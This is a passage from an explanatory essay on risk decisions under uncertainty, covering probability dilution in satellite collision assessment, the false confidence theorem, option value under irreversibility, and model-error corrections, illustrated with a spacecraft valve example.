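The two objects usually pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight near the closest approach. Analysts can therefore treat the encounter as two-dimensional, in a plane perpendicular to the relative velocity. They put one object at the origin and use tracking data to estimate where the other will cross the plane. They model each object as a sphere, so the two collide if the true crossing point is within a distance R of the origin, where R is the sum of the two radii.

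The tracking errors are assumed to follow a Gaussian distribution. If they have the same standard deviation σ in every direction and the estimated crossing point is x, the collision probability is the part of a bell curve centred on x that falls inside the disc:

P = ∬ (1/2πσ²) exp(−|ξ − x|²/2σ²) dξ, over all points ξ with |ξ| ≤ R

When the disc is small compared with the errors, the curve is nearly flat across it. The integral is then roughly the height of the curve at the origin multiplied by the disc's area, πR². If D is the estimated miss distance, this gives

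P ≈ (R²/2σ²) × exp(−D²/2σ²)

The table applies the formula to two objects with a combined radius of 20 metres.

| Tracking error σ | Probability if the estimated miss distance is 0 | Probability if it is 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.005 | 0.00000002 |
| 700 m | 0.0004 | 0.00015 |
| 2 km | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| 10 km | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

If the best estimate is a direct hit, the collision probability is 0.005 at a tracking error of 200 metres, which is fifty times ESA's usual threshold. At an error of 2 kilometres it is 0.00005, or half the threshold. Worse tracking makes the satellite look safer, an effect known as probability dilution.

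With an estimated miss distance D of 1 kilometre, the calculated collision probability first rises as the tracking error σ grows, because a collision becomes more consistent with the data. It peaks when σ is D/√2, or about 700 metres, and then falls as the probability distribution spreads over a larger area. Operators see these changes in reverse order as tracking improves. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives the asteroid 2024 YR4 as an example. In such cases the calculated impact probability often rises as observations accumulate and then drops once the remaining error is small.

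Balch and colleagues point out that dilution would make sense if σ described real variation in the satellite's path. If two satellites were certain to collide and one fired a faulty thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. But σ describes errors in the data, and worse data does not change the satellite's path.

### Collisions that a threshold would miss

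Suppose that two objects are heading for a direct hit, so the true miss distance is zero. Because of tracking errors, the estimated distance will be larger. The chance that it exceeds D is exp(−D²/2σ²), which is also the last factor in the formula for P. It follows that the calculated probability falls below a threshold T, and the operators dismiss the warning, with probability

T ÷ (R²/2σ²) = 2Tσ²/R²

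This is the threshold divided by the highest probability the calculation can give at that level of error. If the threshold is higher than that maximum, the operators will dismiss every collision.

Balch and colleagues report that, at NASA's threshold of 0.00044, operators identify 91.2 per cent of impending direct hits as high risk when σ is 10 times R. The share falls to 64.8 per cent when σ is 20 times R, and to zero above 33.74 times R. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, no collision can trigger the warning until the error falls below about 170 metres. Errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres in predictions made more than a week ahead.

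Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit between two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, using a prediction error of 100 metres. The calculated collision probability was below 0.0001 in 2 per cent of them. An operator who took that threshold to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of dismissing a real collision would underestimate the chance by a factor of 200.

These percentages apply only when a collision is about to happen, which is very rare. Carpenter and colleagues count only one missed detection so far, the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

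### The theorem and its proof

Balch and colleagues argue that the satellite problem is an example of false confidence, which affects every method that describes uncertainty about a fixed, continuous quantity with an ordinary probability distribution. Their theorem assumes that the distribution has a density with a finite peak, which is true of most posteriors used in practice.

Let θ be the true value of the quantity, and choose any α and p between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A of possible values that does not contain θ, such that

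Pr(the posterior probability of A is at least 1 − α) ≥ p

The outer probability is taken over repeated data sets, with θ fixed. With α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, for example, there is a false statement that receives a probability of at least 99 per cent in at least 99 per cent of data sets.

The proof is short:

1. The height of the posterior's peak varies with the data, but there is some height η that it stays below with probability at least p.
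2. Draw a region B around θ with size α/η, where size means length, area or volume, depending on the number of dimensions.
3. The posterior probability of B is at most the peak height multiplied by the size of B, so it is at most α whenever the peak is below η.
4. Let A be everything outside B. Probabilities add up to 1, so A receives at least 1 − α. But θ is in B, so the statement that the true value lies in A is false.

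In the satellite problem, B is the collision disc and A is the statement that the objects will miss. The probability density has a peak height of 1/(2πσ²) and the disc has an area of πR², so the collision probability cannot exceed R²/(2σ²). With a combined radius R of 20 metres and an error σ of 200 metres, the operators will be at least 99.5 per cent confident of a miss whatever data they receive, even just before a collision.

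The last step of the proof depends on additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite sum to 1. Operators must therefore assign to a miss any probability they do not assign to a collision, even when the data provide little evidence for either.

### Which statements are affected

One Bayesian reply is that the theorem concerns only some statements, many of which are of no interest. A commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside it. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that some of the affected statements are trivial, but objects that analysts generally don't know in advance which statements are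 affected.

The problem can also affect large regions. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the most extreme cases occur when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one of their examples, an analyst estimates the ratio of two averages, 0.1 and 0.01, from 100 noisy measurements of each. The true ratio is 10, but in more than 80 per cent of data sets, the posterior assigns at most 5 per cent probability to the range from 6 to 14.

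The miss distance is also a non-linear function of two coordinates, and errors in either direction tend to make it look larger. If the true distance is zero and the error in each coordinate is 200 metres, the root-mean-square estimate is about 283 metres. The theorem concerns only some statements, but that limit does not help a satellite operator, because "the objects will miss" is one of them.

The theorem does not cover the probe's valve as the operators modelled it, because the valve has only two possible conditions and the theorem requires a continuous quantity. If the prior odds are even and the model is correct, the posterior odds that a defective valve is sound will reach 1,000 to 1 at most once in 1,000 repetitions. The operators' false confidence would have to come from a wrong model or a poorly chosen prior. In the satellite problem, the prior already supplies most of the confidence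 in a miss.

### Priors and base rates

The standard collision calculation contains a prior that operators rarely discuss. Treating the bell curve around the estimate as a posterior means assuming that, before any tracking, the other object was equally likely to cross the plane anywhere, out to infinity. Because almost all of that plane is far from the satellite, this prior makes a collision very improbable before any data arrive, and data are unlikely to raise that probability by a large factor. Martin, who helped to prove the theorem, objects to priors that analysts adopt for convenience, but he accepts that false confidence is not a concern if the prior reflects genuine information and the analyst judges the method by its average performance under that prior.

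Carpenter and colleagues tried a more realistic prior, which assumes that the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the region operators search for conjunctions. The collision disc typically takes up about a millionth of that region's cross-section, so the prior probability of a collision is about one in a million. This prior is easier to defend, but it usually changes the calculated probability very little, and dilution remains.

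They also fitted a prior to data on past conjunctions. The prior's average miss distance was about 5.3 kilometres, which they thought was surprisingly small and possibly a numerical artefact. The fitted formula implies that about 5 per cent of conjunctions have a true miss distance below 20 metres, which can't be right when collisions are so rare. An informative prior can therefore change the answer greatly, but it improves the answer only if it is accurate for very small distances, where there are almost no data.

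The strongest reply is that a low probability based on poor data may be correct. Suppose that one conjunction in a million would end in a collision, and that the tracking is too poor to show which one. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, moving the satellite is worthwhile only when the probability of collision is above 0.0001, a hundred times the base rate. The operators should therefore leave the satellite where it is, although they will fail to prevent the one collision.

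This does not conflict with the theorem. Balch and colleagues calculate how often operators would dismiss a warning if a collision were coming, while the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that a collision is coming, given the observed data. If the prior is accurate, the average calculated risk over all the data that might arrive equals the base rate, however large the tracking errors are. Poor tracking gives every conjunction a similar low probability, whereas good tracking gives a few conjunctions a high probability and the rest almost none.

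The base-rate reply is a good reason not to manoeuvre on poor data if the base rate is known and the operator wants to minimise average loss, but it isn't a reason to stop tracking. If σ is so large that the calculation could not have exceeded the threshold, a result below the threshold adds no reassurance, and the operators should seek better data while they still can. The reply is weaker for the probe because its operators have no record of how often valves like theirs fail, whereas satellite operators have records of tens of thousands of conjunctions.

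### Belief, plausibility and confidence regions

Balch and colleagues propose to avoid false confidence by giving up additivity. They use two numbers for each statement. Belief measures how much the evidence supports the statement, and plausibility measures how little the evidence counts against it. They are related by

plausibility of A = 1 − belief in not-A

With ordinary probabilities, belief and plausibility are equal. Otherwise, belief can be lower than plausibility, and the difference between them measures how much the evidence leaves open. When the data are poor, the operators can have no belief in a collision and no belief in a miss, while regarding both as fully plausible.

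To rule out false confidence, they require that a false statement receive a belief of 1 − α or more in at most a proportion α of data sets. Beliefs based on confidence regions satisfy this condition. A 99 per cent confidence region comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 99 per cent of repetitions. The operators give a belief of 0.99 to any statement that is true throughout the region, and zero to any other.

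Operators would draw an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and manoeuvre whenever the two ellipsoids overlap, allowing for the size of the objects. If each ellipsoid fails to contain its object with probability α, the operators miss at most a fraction 2α of impending collisions. For ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations, this limit is 0.227 per cent. The guarantee assumes that the errors are Gaussian and unbiased and that their size is estimated correctly, so a misspecified model would invalidate it too.

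The drawback is many unnecessary manoeuvres. With errors of 2 kilometres, each ellipsoid would reach 8 kilometres from its centre, and few conjunctions would pass the test. Balch and colleagues therefore advise operators to collect more data before manoeuvring if there is time, because more data shrinks the ellipsoids.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian analysis has difficulties here. They examine a simplified version of the problem that has an exact solution and propose a different frequentist method.

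### Testing for a collision

Carpenter and colleagues apply a statistical test to the miss distance. They start from the hypothesis that the objects will collide and dismiss the warning only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. The measure is a P-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least as far from a collision as the actual one, if a collision were really coming. For a direct hit with equal errors in every direction, it is

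P-value = exp(−D²/2σ²)

The P-value is the collision probability without the factor R²/2σ², which causes the dilution. With an estimated miss distance of 1 kilometre and an error of 2 kilometres, the collision probability is 0.00004 but the P-value is 0.88. This means that the data provide almost no evidence against a collision, not that a collision is 88 per cent likely. Larger errors always increase the P-value.

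To compare the two measures, they constructed one collision and one miss from each of 19,317 real encounters. Both measures worked well when the misses were far from the collisions. When the misses were closer, the P-value detected more collisions for the same number of false alarms. But half of the constructed encounters were collisions, compared with perhaps one in a million in practice, so the test shows little about how many false alarms operators would face.

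In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) counted the extra warnings in a NASA data set of 76,225 real conjunctions. They calculated their P-value slightly differently and proved that it is never smaller than the collision probability.

| Warning rule | Conjunctions that both measures flag | Extra conjunctions that only the P-value flags | Conjunctions that only the collision probability flags |
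|---|---|---|---|
| P-value of at least 0.0001 | 315 | 11,261 | 0 |
| P-value of at least 0.1 | 236 | 5,010 | 79 |

The threshold for the collision probability is 0.0001 in both rows. Using the same threshold for the P-value would give operators about 37 times as many warnings. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a P-value threshold of about 0.01 instead, because collisions are rare to begin with. Better tracking would help more. When Elkantassi and colleagues cut the tracking errors in the calculation by 90%, the number of extra warnings fell from 11,261 to 1,594.

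The data set contains no collisions, so it can't show whether any of the extra warnings would have saved a satellite. If one conjunction in a million ends in a collision, a data set of this size would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including a collision.

### Dempster–Shafer classification

Sanchez and colleagues use belief and plausibility differently, in a system based on Dempster–Shafer theory, the branch of mathematics that developed these measures. For each conjunction, operators receive a series of messages with updated estimates of the miss distance and its error, and these sometimes disagree. The system converts the messages into weighted ranges of possible values. The belief that the collision probability exceeds 0.0001 is the total weight of the combinations of ranges that produce only probabilities above that threshold. The plausibility also includes the weight of combinations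 that produce some probabilities above it and some below.

The system then sorts conjunctions by plausibility, the gap between belief and plausibility, and the time left. When a high collision probability is plausible and the gap is small, it recommends a manoeuvre in the last three days. When the gap is large, it labels the conjunction uncertain, and an analyst has to investigate further.

Sanchez and colleagues tested the system on four real conjunctions. It agreed with ESA on one high-risk and one low-risk case, and labelled the other two uncertain. ESA had decided to take no action on the first of these, to which the system gave a plausibility of less than 0.2. The French space agency, CNES, had moved its satellite in response to the second, which had a plausibility close to 1.

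CNES limits dilution by varying the stated tracking errors within a realistic range and using the highest collision probability that results. About a day before the fourth conjunction, the ordinary calculation gave a probability of less than 0.00001, while the CNES method gave more than 0.001. The later messages agreed better with the higher figure.

A larger test used 36,072 conjunctions of ESA's Swarm-A satellite from 2015 to 2022. ESA had selected 20 for closer analysis and manoeuvred for two of them. With all the messages available, Sanchez and colleagues' system also recommended two manoeuvres, but labelled another 293 conjunctions uncertain. Three days before closest approach, when fewer conjunctions had produced messages, it recommended one manoeuvre and labelled 120 conjunctions uncertain. The number of manoeuvres depends heavily on how much uncertainty the system tolerates before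 it withholds a recommendation. With the most tolerant of the three settings tested, it recommended 220 manoeuvres instead of two.

The extra analysis might be practical for about 37 conjunctions a year, but the system does not remove dilution. It calculates the belief and plausibility that the standard collision probability exceeds 0.0001, which is impossible when σ is more than about 71 times R. If σ is that large in every message in a series and throughout the ranges built from them, the plausibility is zero and the system recommends no action in the last three days, even if the best estimate is a direct hit.

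## What irreversibility adds to the decision

A satellite operator with poor tracking data can often wait for another measurement before deciding whether to manoeuvre. The probe's operators can wait too, but only until the next manoeuvre, after which nobody can repair the valve. Until then, they can inspect it and repair any fault they find. Comparing pL with C leaves out the value of this chance to inspect and repair.

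Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. In the probe example, the loss from a failed valve is permanent, but the figure of 1,000 units already includes that. The decision is irreversible in a different sense, because once the probe has flown on, the operators can't act on anything they learn about the valve.

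Kirk (2026) argues in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* that decision-makers should not put a permanent failure on the same scale as other losses. They should first compare strategies by chance of survival, and consider other payoffs only to break ties. If a valve failure would end the mission, this rule favours repairing the valve even at a failure probability of one in a billion. But Kirk's proof requires the ranking of strategies not to depend on the value assigned to outcomes after a failure, so it rules out using the 1,000 units from the start. Operators who can say how much worse it is to lose the probe than to make a repair have little reason to accept that condition.

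### The bias towards the irreversible act

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, separately the same year, studied irreversible decisions such as developing a natural area. They found that when better information is still to come, analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their expected values favour the irreversible act too much.

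Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof. A landowner can develop land now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period, when the benefits will be known. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. Let θ stand for what the owner does not yet know, and E for the expected value.

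Value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An analyst who works with expected values puts the value of waiting at only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If the value of waiting is calculated as though the owner must choose the land's later use before learning θ, the result can't be higher than the correct value. An owner who learns θ first can choose the better use in every case, while one who chooses beforehand must pick a single use for all cases. The difference between the two values is the quasi-option value, which many economists simply call option value. It is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The value of developing now is the same in both calculations, because development leaves nothing to decide later, so any error makes waiting look less valuable than it is.

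*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses a version in which development eventually brings either a gain or a loss. Suppose development yields 2 units in the first period and then, with equal probability, a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, while preserved land yields nothing. Developing now is worth 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. An analyst who averages 10 and −8 values waiting at 1 and recommends development. But an owner who waits will develop only if the result is a gain, so waiting is worth 5 and the owner should wait. The option value is 4, the difference between the two valuations of waiting.

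If the first-period benefit were 5 instead of 2, developing now would be worth 6 and would still be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never denied that developing now can be the better choice. An irreversible act can be right, provided that the comparison includes the value of what the owner could learn by waiting.

In their 1994 book on investment, Dixit and Pindyck define option value differently, as how much the chance to wait adds to the value of a now-or-never choice. In the land example this is 5 − 3 = 2. Fisher argued that the two definitions were equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why they are not. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who waits, whether or not waiting is the best choice. If the first-period benefit were 5, the owner should develop at once. Quasi-option value would still be 4,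 but Dixit and Pindyck's measure would be zero.

The value of information for the whole decision is the improvement over the best choice available without learning, which is again 5 − 3 = 2. Hanemann shows in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that quasi-option value is distinct from this quantity but bounded below by it. Quasi-option value is larger in the example because waiting without learning is worth 2 units less than developing now, and the first 2 units of quasi-option value only make up that difference.

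### Inspecting the valve

For the probe, the irreversible act is to carry out the manoeuvre with the valve unrepaired. Suppose the operators can first inspect the valve for 0.1 units. The inspection finds a real fault nine times in ten and never reports a fault in a sound valve. They repair the valve if the inspection finds a fault, and otherwise leave it alone. If the failure probability is p, the expected costs are:

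- leave alone: 1,000p
- inspect first: 0.1 + (0.9p × 1) + (0.1p × 1,000) = 0.1 + 100.9p
- repair at once: 1

Leaving the valve alone is best when p is below about 0.00011, inspecting it is best when p is between about 0.00011 and 0.0089, and repairing it at once is best when p is higher.

| Failure probability | Leave alone | Inspect first | Repair at once | Value of the inspection before its cost |
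|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1001 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 3.13 | 1 | 0 |

The inspection is worth most at the repair threshold of 0.001, where leaving the valve alone and repairing it look equally good. Below the threshold, the inspection's value is the chance of finding a fault, 0.9p, multiplied by the 999 units that finding it would save. When p is one in a million, that value is about 0.0009 units, less than a hundredth of what the inspection costs. Even a perfect inspection would be worth only about 0.001 units.

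The overconfident posterior therefore leads the operators to reject both the repair and the inspection that could show the posterior is wrong. They use that same posterior to calculate how likely the inspection is to find a fault. Suppose the valve's failure probability is really 0.002 because it can seize in the cold. An inspection that could detect this would reduce the expected loss from 2 units to 0.3. The operators reject it because they expect it to find a fault in only nine cases out of ten million.

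Arrow and Fisher's result guarantees that the option value of waiting is never negative, but its size depends on the decision-maker's own probabilities. Operators who correctly apply the theory to a posterior failure probability of one in a million will add less than a thousandth of a unit to the case for waiting.

If the posterior is right, the operators are right to refuse the inspection, because inspecting a million such valves would cost 100,000 units and save about 900. But they can't tell from this calculation whether the posterior is right.

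Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, credits Bernanke with the "bad news principle" that the value of waiting depends only on the outcomes in which the decision-maker would regret having acted. For the valve, that outcome is a failure, so the value of the inspection depends entirely on the probability of failure. This is a tail probability, which a misspecified model or a crude approximation is most likely to get badly wrong.

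After enough successful checks, the operators also stop considering an inspection. By their calculation, they should repair the valve at once after up to six passes, inspect it after seven to thirteen, and leave it alone after fourteen or more. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sensor is stuck, the probability of a defect after fourteen passes is about 0.16 instead of the 0.00006 they calculate, which is high enough that they should repair the valve at once.

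After all twenty passes, a 1 in 790,000 chance of a stuck sensor would justify the inspection, which would have to use a different sensor. NASA's managers turned down a check of this kind in 2003, when engineers asked for images of the space shuttle Columbia.

### When waiting does not help

According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, the argument for waiting requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A leak test has no option value if the danger is that the valve will seize, and no test has option value if the operators get the result after the manoeuvre.

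Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to extract. The need to drill in order to learn strengthens the case for some development. They think such cases are less common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage, because biologists can study the plants in a forest without felling it. Learning by acting also requires a decision that people can make in stages. If a valve fault shows up only after the manoeuvre, flying on would reveal it too late to be of use.

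Waiting also has drawbacks, some of them irreversible. Delaying the manoeuvre might use up propellant or miss a favourable alignment of the planets. The inspection is never worth more than about 0.9 units, so if the delay raises its total cost above that, the operators should choose immediately between repairing the valve and leaving it alone, whatever the failure probability.

In other cases, both acting and waiting have consequences that cannot be undone. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes how this happens with pollution. Money spent on reducing emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, but pollution that stays in the environment does lasting damage, which favours acting early.

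In an example from Pindyck, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy immediately has a net benefit of $0.5 billion by an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is high increases the net benefit by $0.087 billion. If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better than waiting by $0.162 billion. Both cases involve uncertainty and irreversibility, so knowing that a decision involves both is not enough to determine whether to wait.

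A repair can also do irreversible harm. Suppose that opening the coolant system to reach the valve has a 1 in 500 chance of destroying it, with the same loss of 1,000 units. The average loss from repairing is then 3 units, and the repair threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.003. At a failure probability of 0.002, repairing the valve without inspecting it would be worse than leaving it alone. An inspection without this risk becomes more useful because it avoids dangerous repairs to most sound valves, and it is now the best choice up to a failure probability of about 0.028. The same limits apply if the repair is safe but takes resources meant for the instrument, since the effective loss from repairing is then also 3 units. The operators would also have to estimate the chance of damage, which they could underestimate for the same reasons as the chance of failure.

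These examples involve all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to commit, irreversibility favors holding back in fewer cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### When the probabilities are ambiguous

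The operators might not trust any single failure probability. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one.

In their simplest model, the firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the economy booms or slumps. Suppose the factory costs 10 units and earns 4 in the first period, then 14 in a boom or 4 in a slump, and ignore interest. If a boom has a probability of 0.5, building now is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2. If the firm knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, it uses 0.3, and the values fall to 1 and 1.2. Ambiguity lowers both values, but it lowers the value of building now by more, so the firm waits.

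Ambiguity can also lead people to commit sooner. In an example from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004), a project costs 145 units and is initially worth 100, and its value rises or falls by half its current amount in each of two periods. A very impatient investor values a payoff one period away at a fifth of its amount. After one rise, investing yields 5 immediately. If the probability of another rise is one half, waiting for it is worth 8, so the investor waits. An investor who fears that the probability could be as low as one quarter values waiting at only 4 and invests at once.

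According to Miao and Wang, the results conflict because the models differ in what remains ambiguous after the commitment. Their investor receives a known amount and faces no further ambiguity, whereas Nishimura and Ozaki's firm still faces a possible slump after it builds the factory. A valve repair that always works is like the investor's choice because it ends the ambiguity that would remain if the operators kept flying. Ambiguity should therefore make the operators more willing to repair or inspect. For example, if they think the failure probability might be as high as 0.002 and judge each option by that figure, they will inspect.

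This helps only if the range of probabilities is wide enough. In Nishimura and Ozaki's full model, all the probability distributions the firm considers must assign zero probability to the same events. If the operators' original model gives valve wear a probability of zero, so will every alternative they consider.

### Beliefs that stop being tested

A decision-maker who could inspect the valve repeatedly might still never do so. Berk's theorem about misspecified models concerns data that arrive whatever anyone does. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes that case from one in which the decision-maker's actions determine the data. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) analyse an example of the second case in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*. An agent considers two hypotheses, both false, and learns only from the payoffs of its own actions. An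 action is informative if the hypotheses predict different payoffs for it. Both hypotheses predict the same payoff for an uninformative action, so taking it never changes the agent's belief.

If the agent is uncertain and cares enough about the future, it will give up some immediate payoff to experiment. But however patient it is, once it is close enough to certain, it takes whichever action looks best at that moment. If that action gives it no new information, the agent can keep taking it forever.

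Fudenberg and colleagues apply this to a choice between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that the agent believes has either a high or a low average payoff. Suppose the safe action pays 3 and the risky one pays 4 on average, but the agent believes the risky one's average is either 0 or 10. Since 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, the agent gradually concludes from the risky action's results that its average is 0. The agent is certain to switch to the safe action eventually, and then never returns to the risky one, although it pays more, because taking the safe action gives no information about the risky one's payoff.

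Leaving the valve uninspected resembles the safe action in the model, in that it gives the operators no new evidence about the valve before the manoeuvre. The comparison is loose, since the agent in the model chooses again at every moment and could go back at any time, although it never does. The probe's operators can't go back after the manoeuvre.

More experimentation does not necessarily correct a wrong model either. In another example, a seller considers two hypotheses about how strongly demand responds to price, and both are wrong. The best price under each hypothesis produces sales that favour the other hypothesis. A patient seller keeps switching between prices and never reaches a settled belief, while an impatient one ends up at an intermediate price and learns nothing from the sales.

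### When to abort a mission

Operators who can't repair a fault may still be able to turn back. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) calculates when operators of systems such as drones should do so. It models the system as normal, defective or failed. A failure is obvious, but the operators have to infer a defect from unreliable sensor readings. Aborting takes time, and the system may fail on the way back.

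Once a mission has lasted beyond a certain time, aborting is never worthwhile. Before then, in the simplest version of the model, the operators should abort only if the probability of a defect lies within a certain range. The upper end of that range is below 1, so they should carry on when they are almost certain of a defect. Common rules that call for an abort as soon as a defect is confirmed therefore can't be optimal. A likely explanation is that a defective system may not survive the return journey, so the operators might as well try to finish the mission.

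Operators should also continue when the probability of a defect is below the range, so if they greatly underestimate that probability, they would keep a defective drone in the air. The policy is optimal only if engineers know how the system deteriorates and how its sensors behave. In some of Sun and colleagues' numerical results, assuming a simpler pattern for the time between a defect and a failure raised the cost by nearly 20 per cent.

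## Rules that correct the probability before deciding

Rules for when to inspect or abort lead to bad decisions if operators put too low a failure probability into them. One remedy is to correct the probability first, then decide by expected loss as before. To correct it, operators can allow for the chance that their model is wrong, give the evidence less weight, or use the least favourable prior that fits what they know.

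### Allowing for a wrong model

A calculated risk is the probability of failure on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the case in which it is not:

P(failure) = (1 − ε)p + εq

Here p is the calculated probability, ε (the model-error probability) is the probability that the model behind it is wrong in a way that matters, and q is the probability of failure if the model is wrong. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

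Suppose the probe's operators think there is a 1 in 100 chance that their model of the valve is badly wrong, so ε is 0.01. If it is, the twenty checks are no evidence about the valve, and the operators return to the even odds they started with, so q is 0.5. The valve's failure probability rises from one in a million to about 0.005. The table uses the same ε and q for all three parts.

| Part | Calculated probability | Corrected probability | Expected loss before correction | Expected loss after correction |
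|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant valve | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Antenna drive | 0.04 | 0.045 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Instrument | 0.3 | 0.302 | 3 | 3.0 |

The valve moves from last place to first. The operators should now repair the valve and the antenna drive, at a total expected cost of about 5 units, compared with 7 for the original plan. If the original calculation was right, changing the plan costs them about 3 units.

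The correction hardly changes the instrument's failure probability, because 0.3 is already much larger than εq. It would have lowered that probability if q had been below 0.3. One objection is that uncertainty about a model might equally well reduce a risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when p is close to zero, practically any value of q is higher than p, so the correction raises the estimate.

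The operators should estimate ε after looking at the data. In the earlier example of a sensor that may be stuck, the twenty passes raise the probability that it is stuck from 0.01 to about 0.64. With ε = 0.64 and q = 0.5, the formula gives 0.32, which matches the full Bayesian calculation. Operators who left ε at 0.01 would get 0.005, which is enough to change the repair plan but more than sixty times too low.

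### How often calculations are wrong

To estimate ε, Ord and colleagues separately consider the probabilities that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculation is correct. The probability that the whole argument is sound is roughly the product of these three.

*Probing the Improbable* gives examples of errors in theory, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat loss to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece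 of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their figures for how often such errors happen come from several fields:

| Type of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers retracted | 0.006 per cent |
| Biomedical papers that would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones | 0.1 to 1 per cent |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1 to 2 per cent |
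| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11 per cent |
| Spreadsheets in real-world use | about 88 per cent |

From the dosing errors, they conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

None of these figures is the ε of a spacecraft risk model. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, and these, like spreadsheet errors, may not affect anything important. A retraction usually means the flaw was serious, but many serious flaws never lead to one. The figures make an ε of one in a billion implausible, but they do not show whether the right value for the valve is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. Comparisons of past spacecraft failures with earlier predictions, including NASA's estimates of unknown risks, are more relevant.

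### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collision would create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter that might convert all the matter around it into more strange matter. In 1999 physicists put the probability of this below 2 in a billion for each year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York operated. Their main evidence was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and stars have survived them.

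The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. They corrected the analysis and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. Fixing the flaw did not reveal a greater danger, which suggests that q can be very small even when ε is not.

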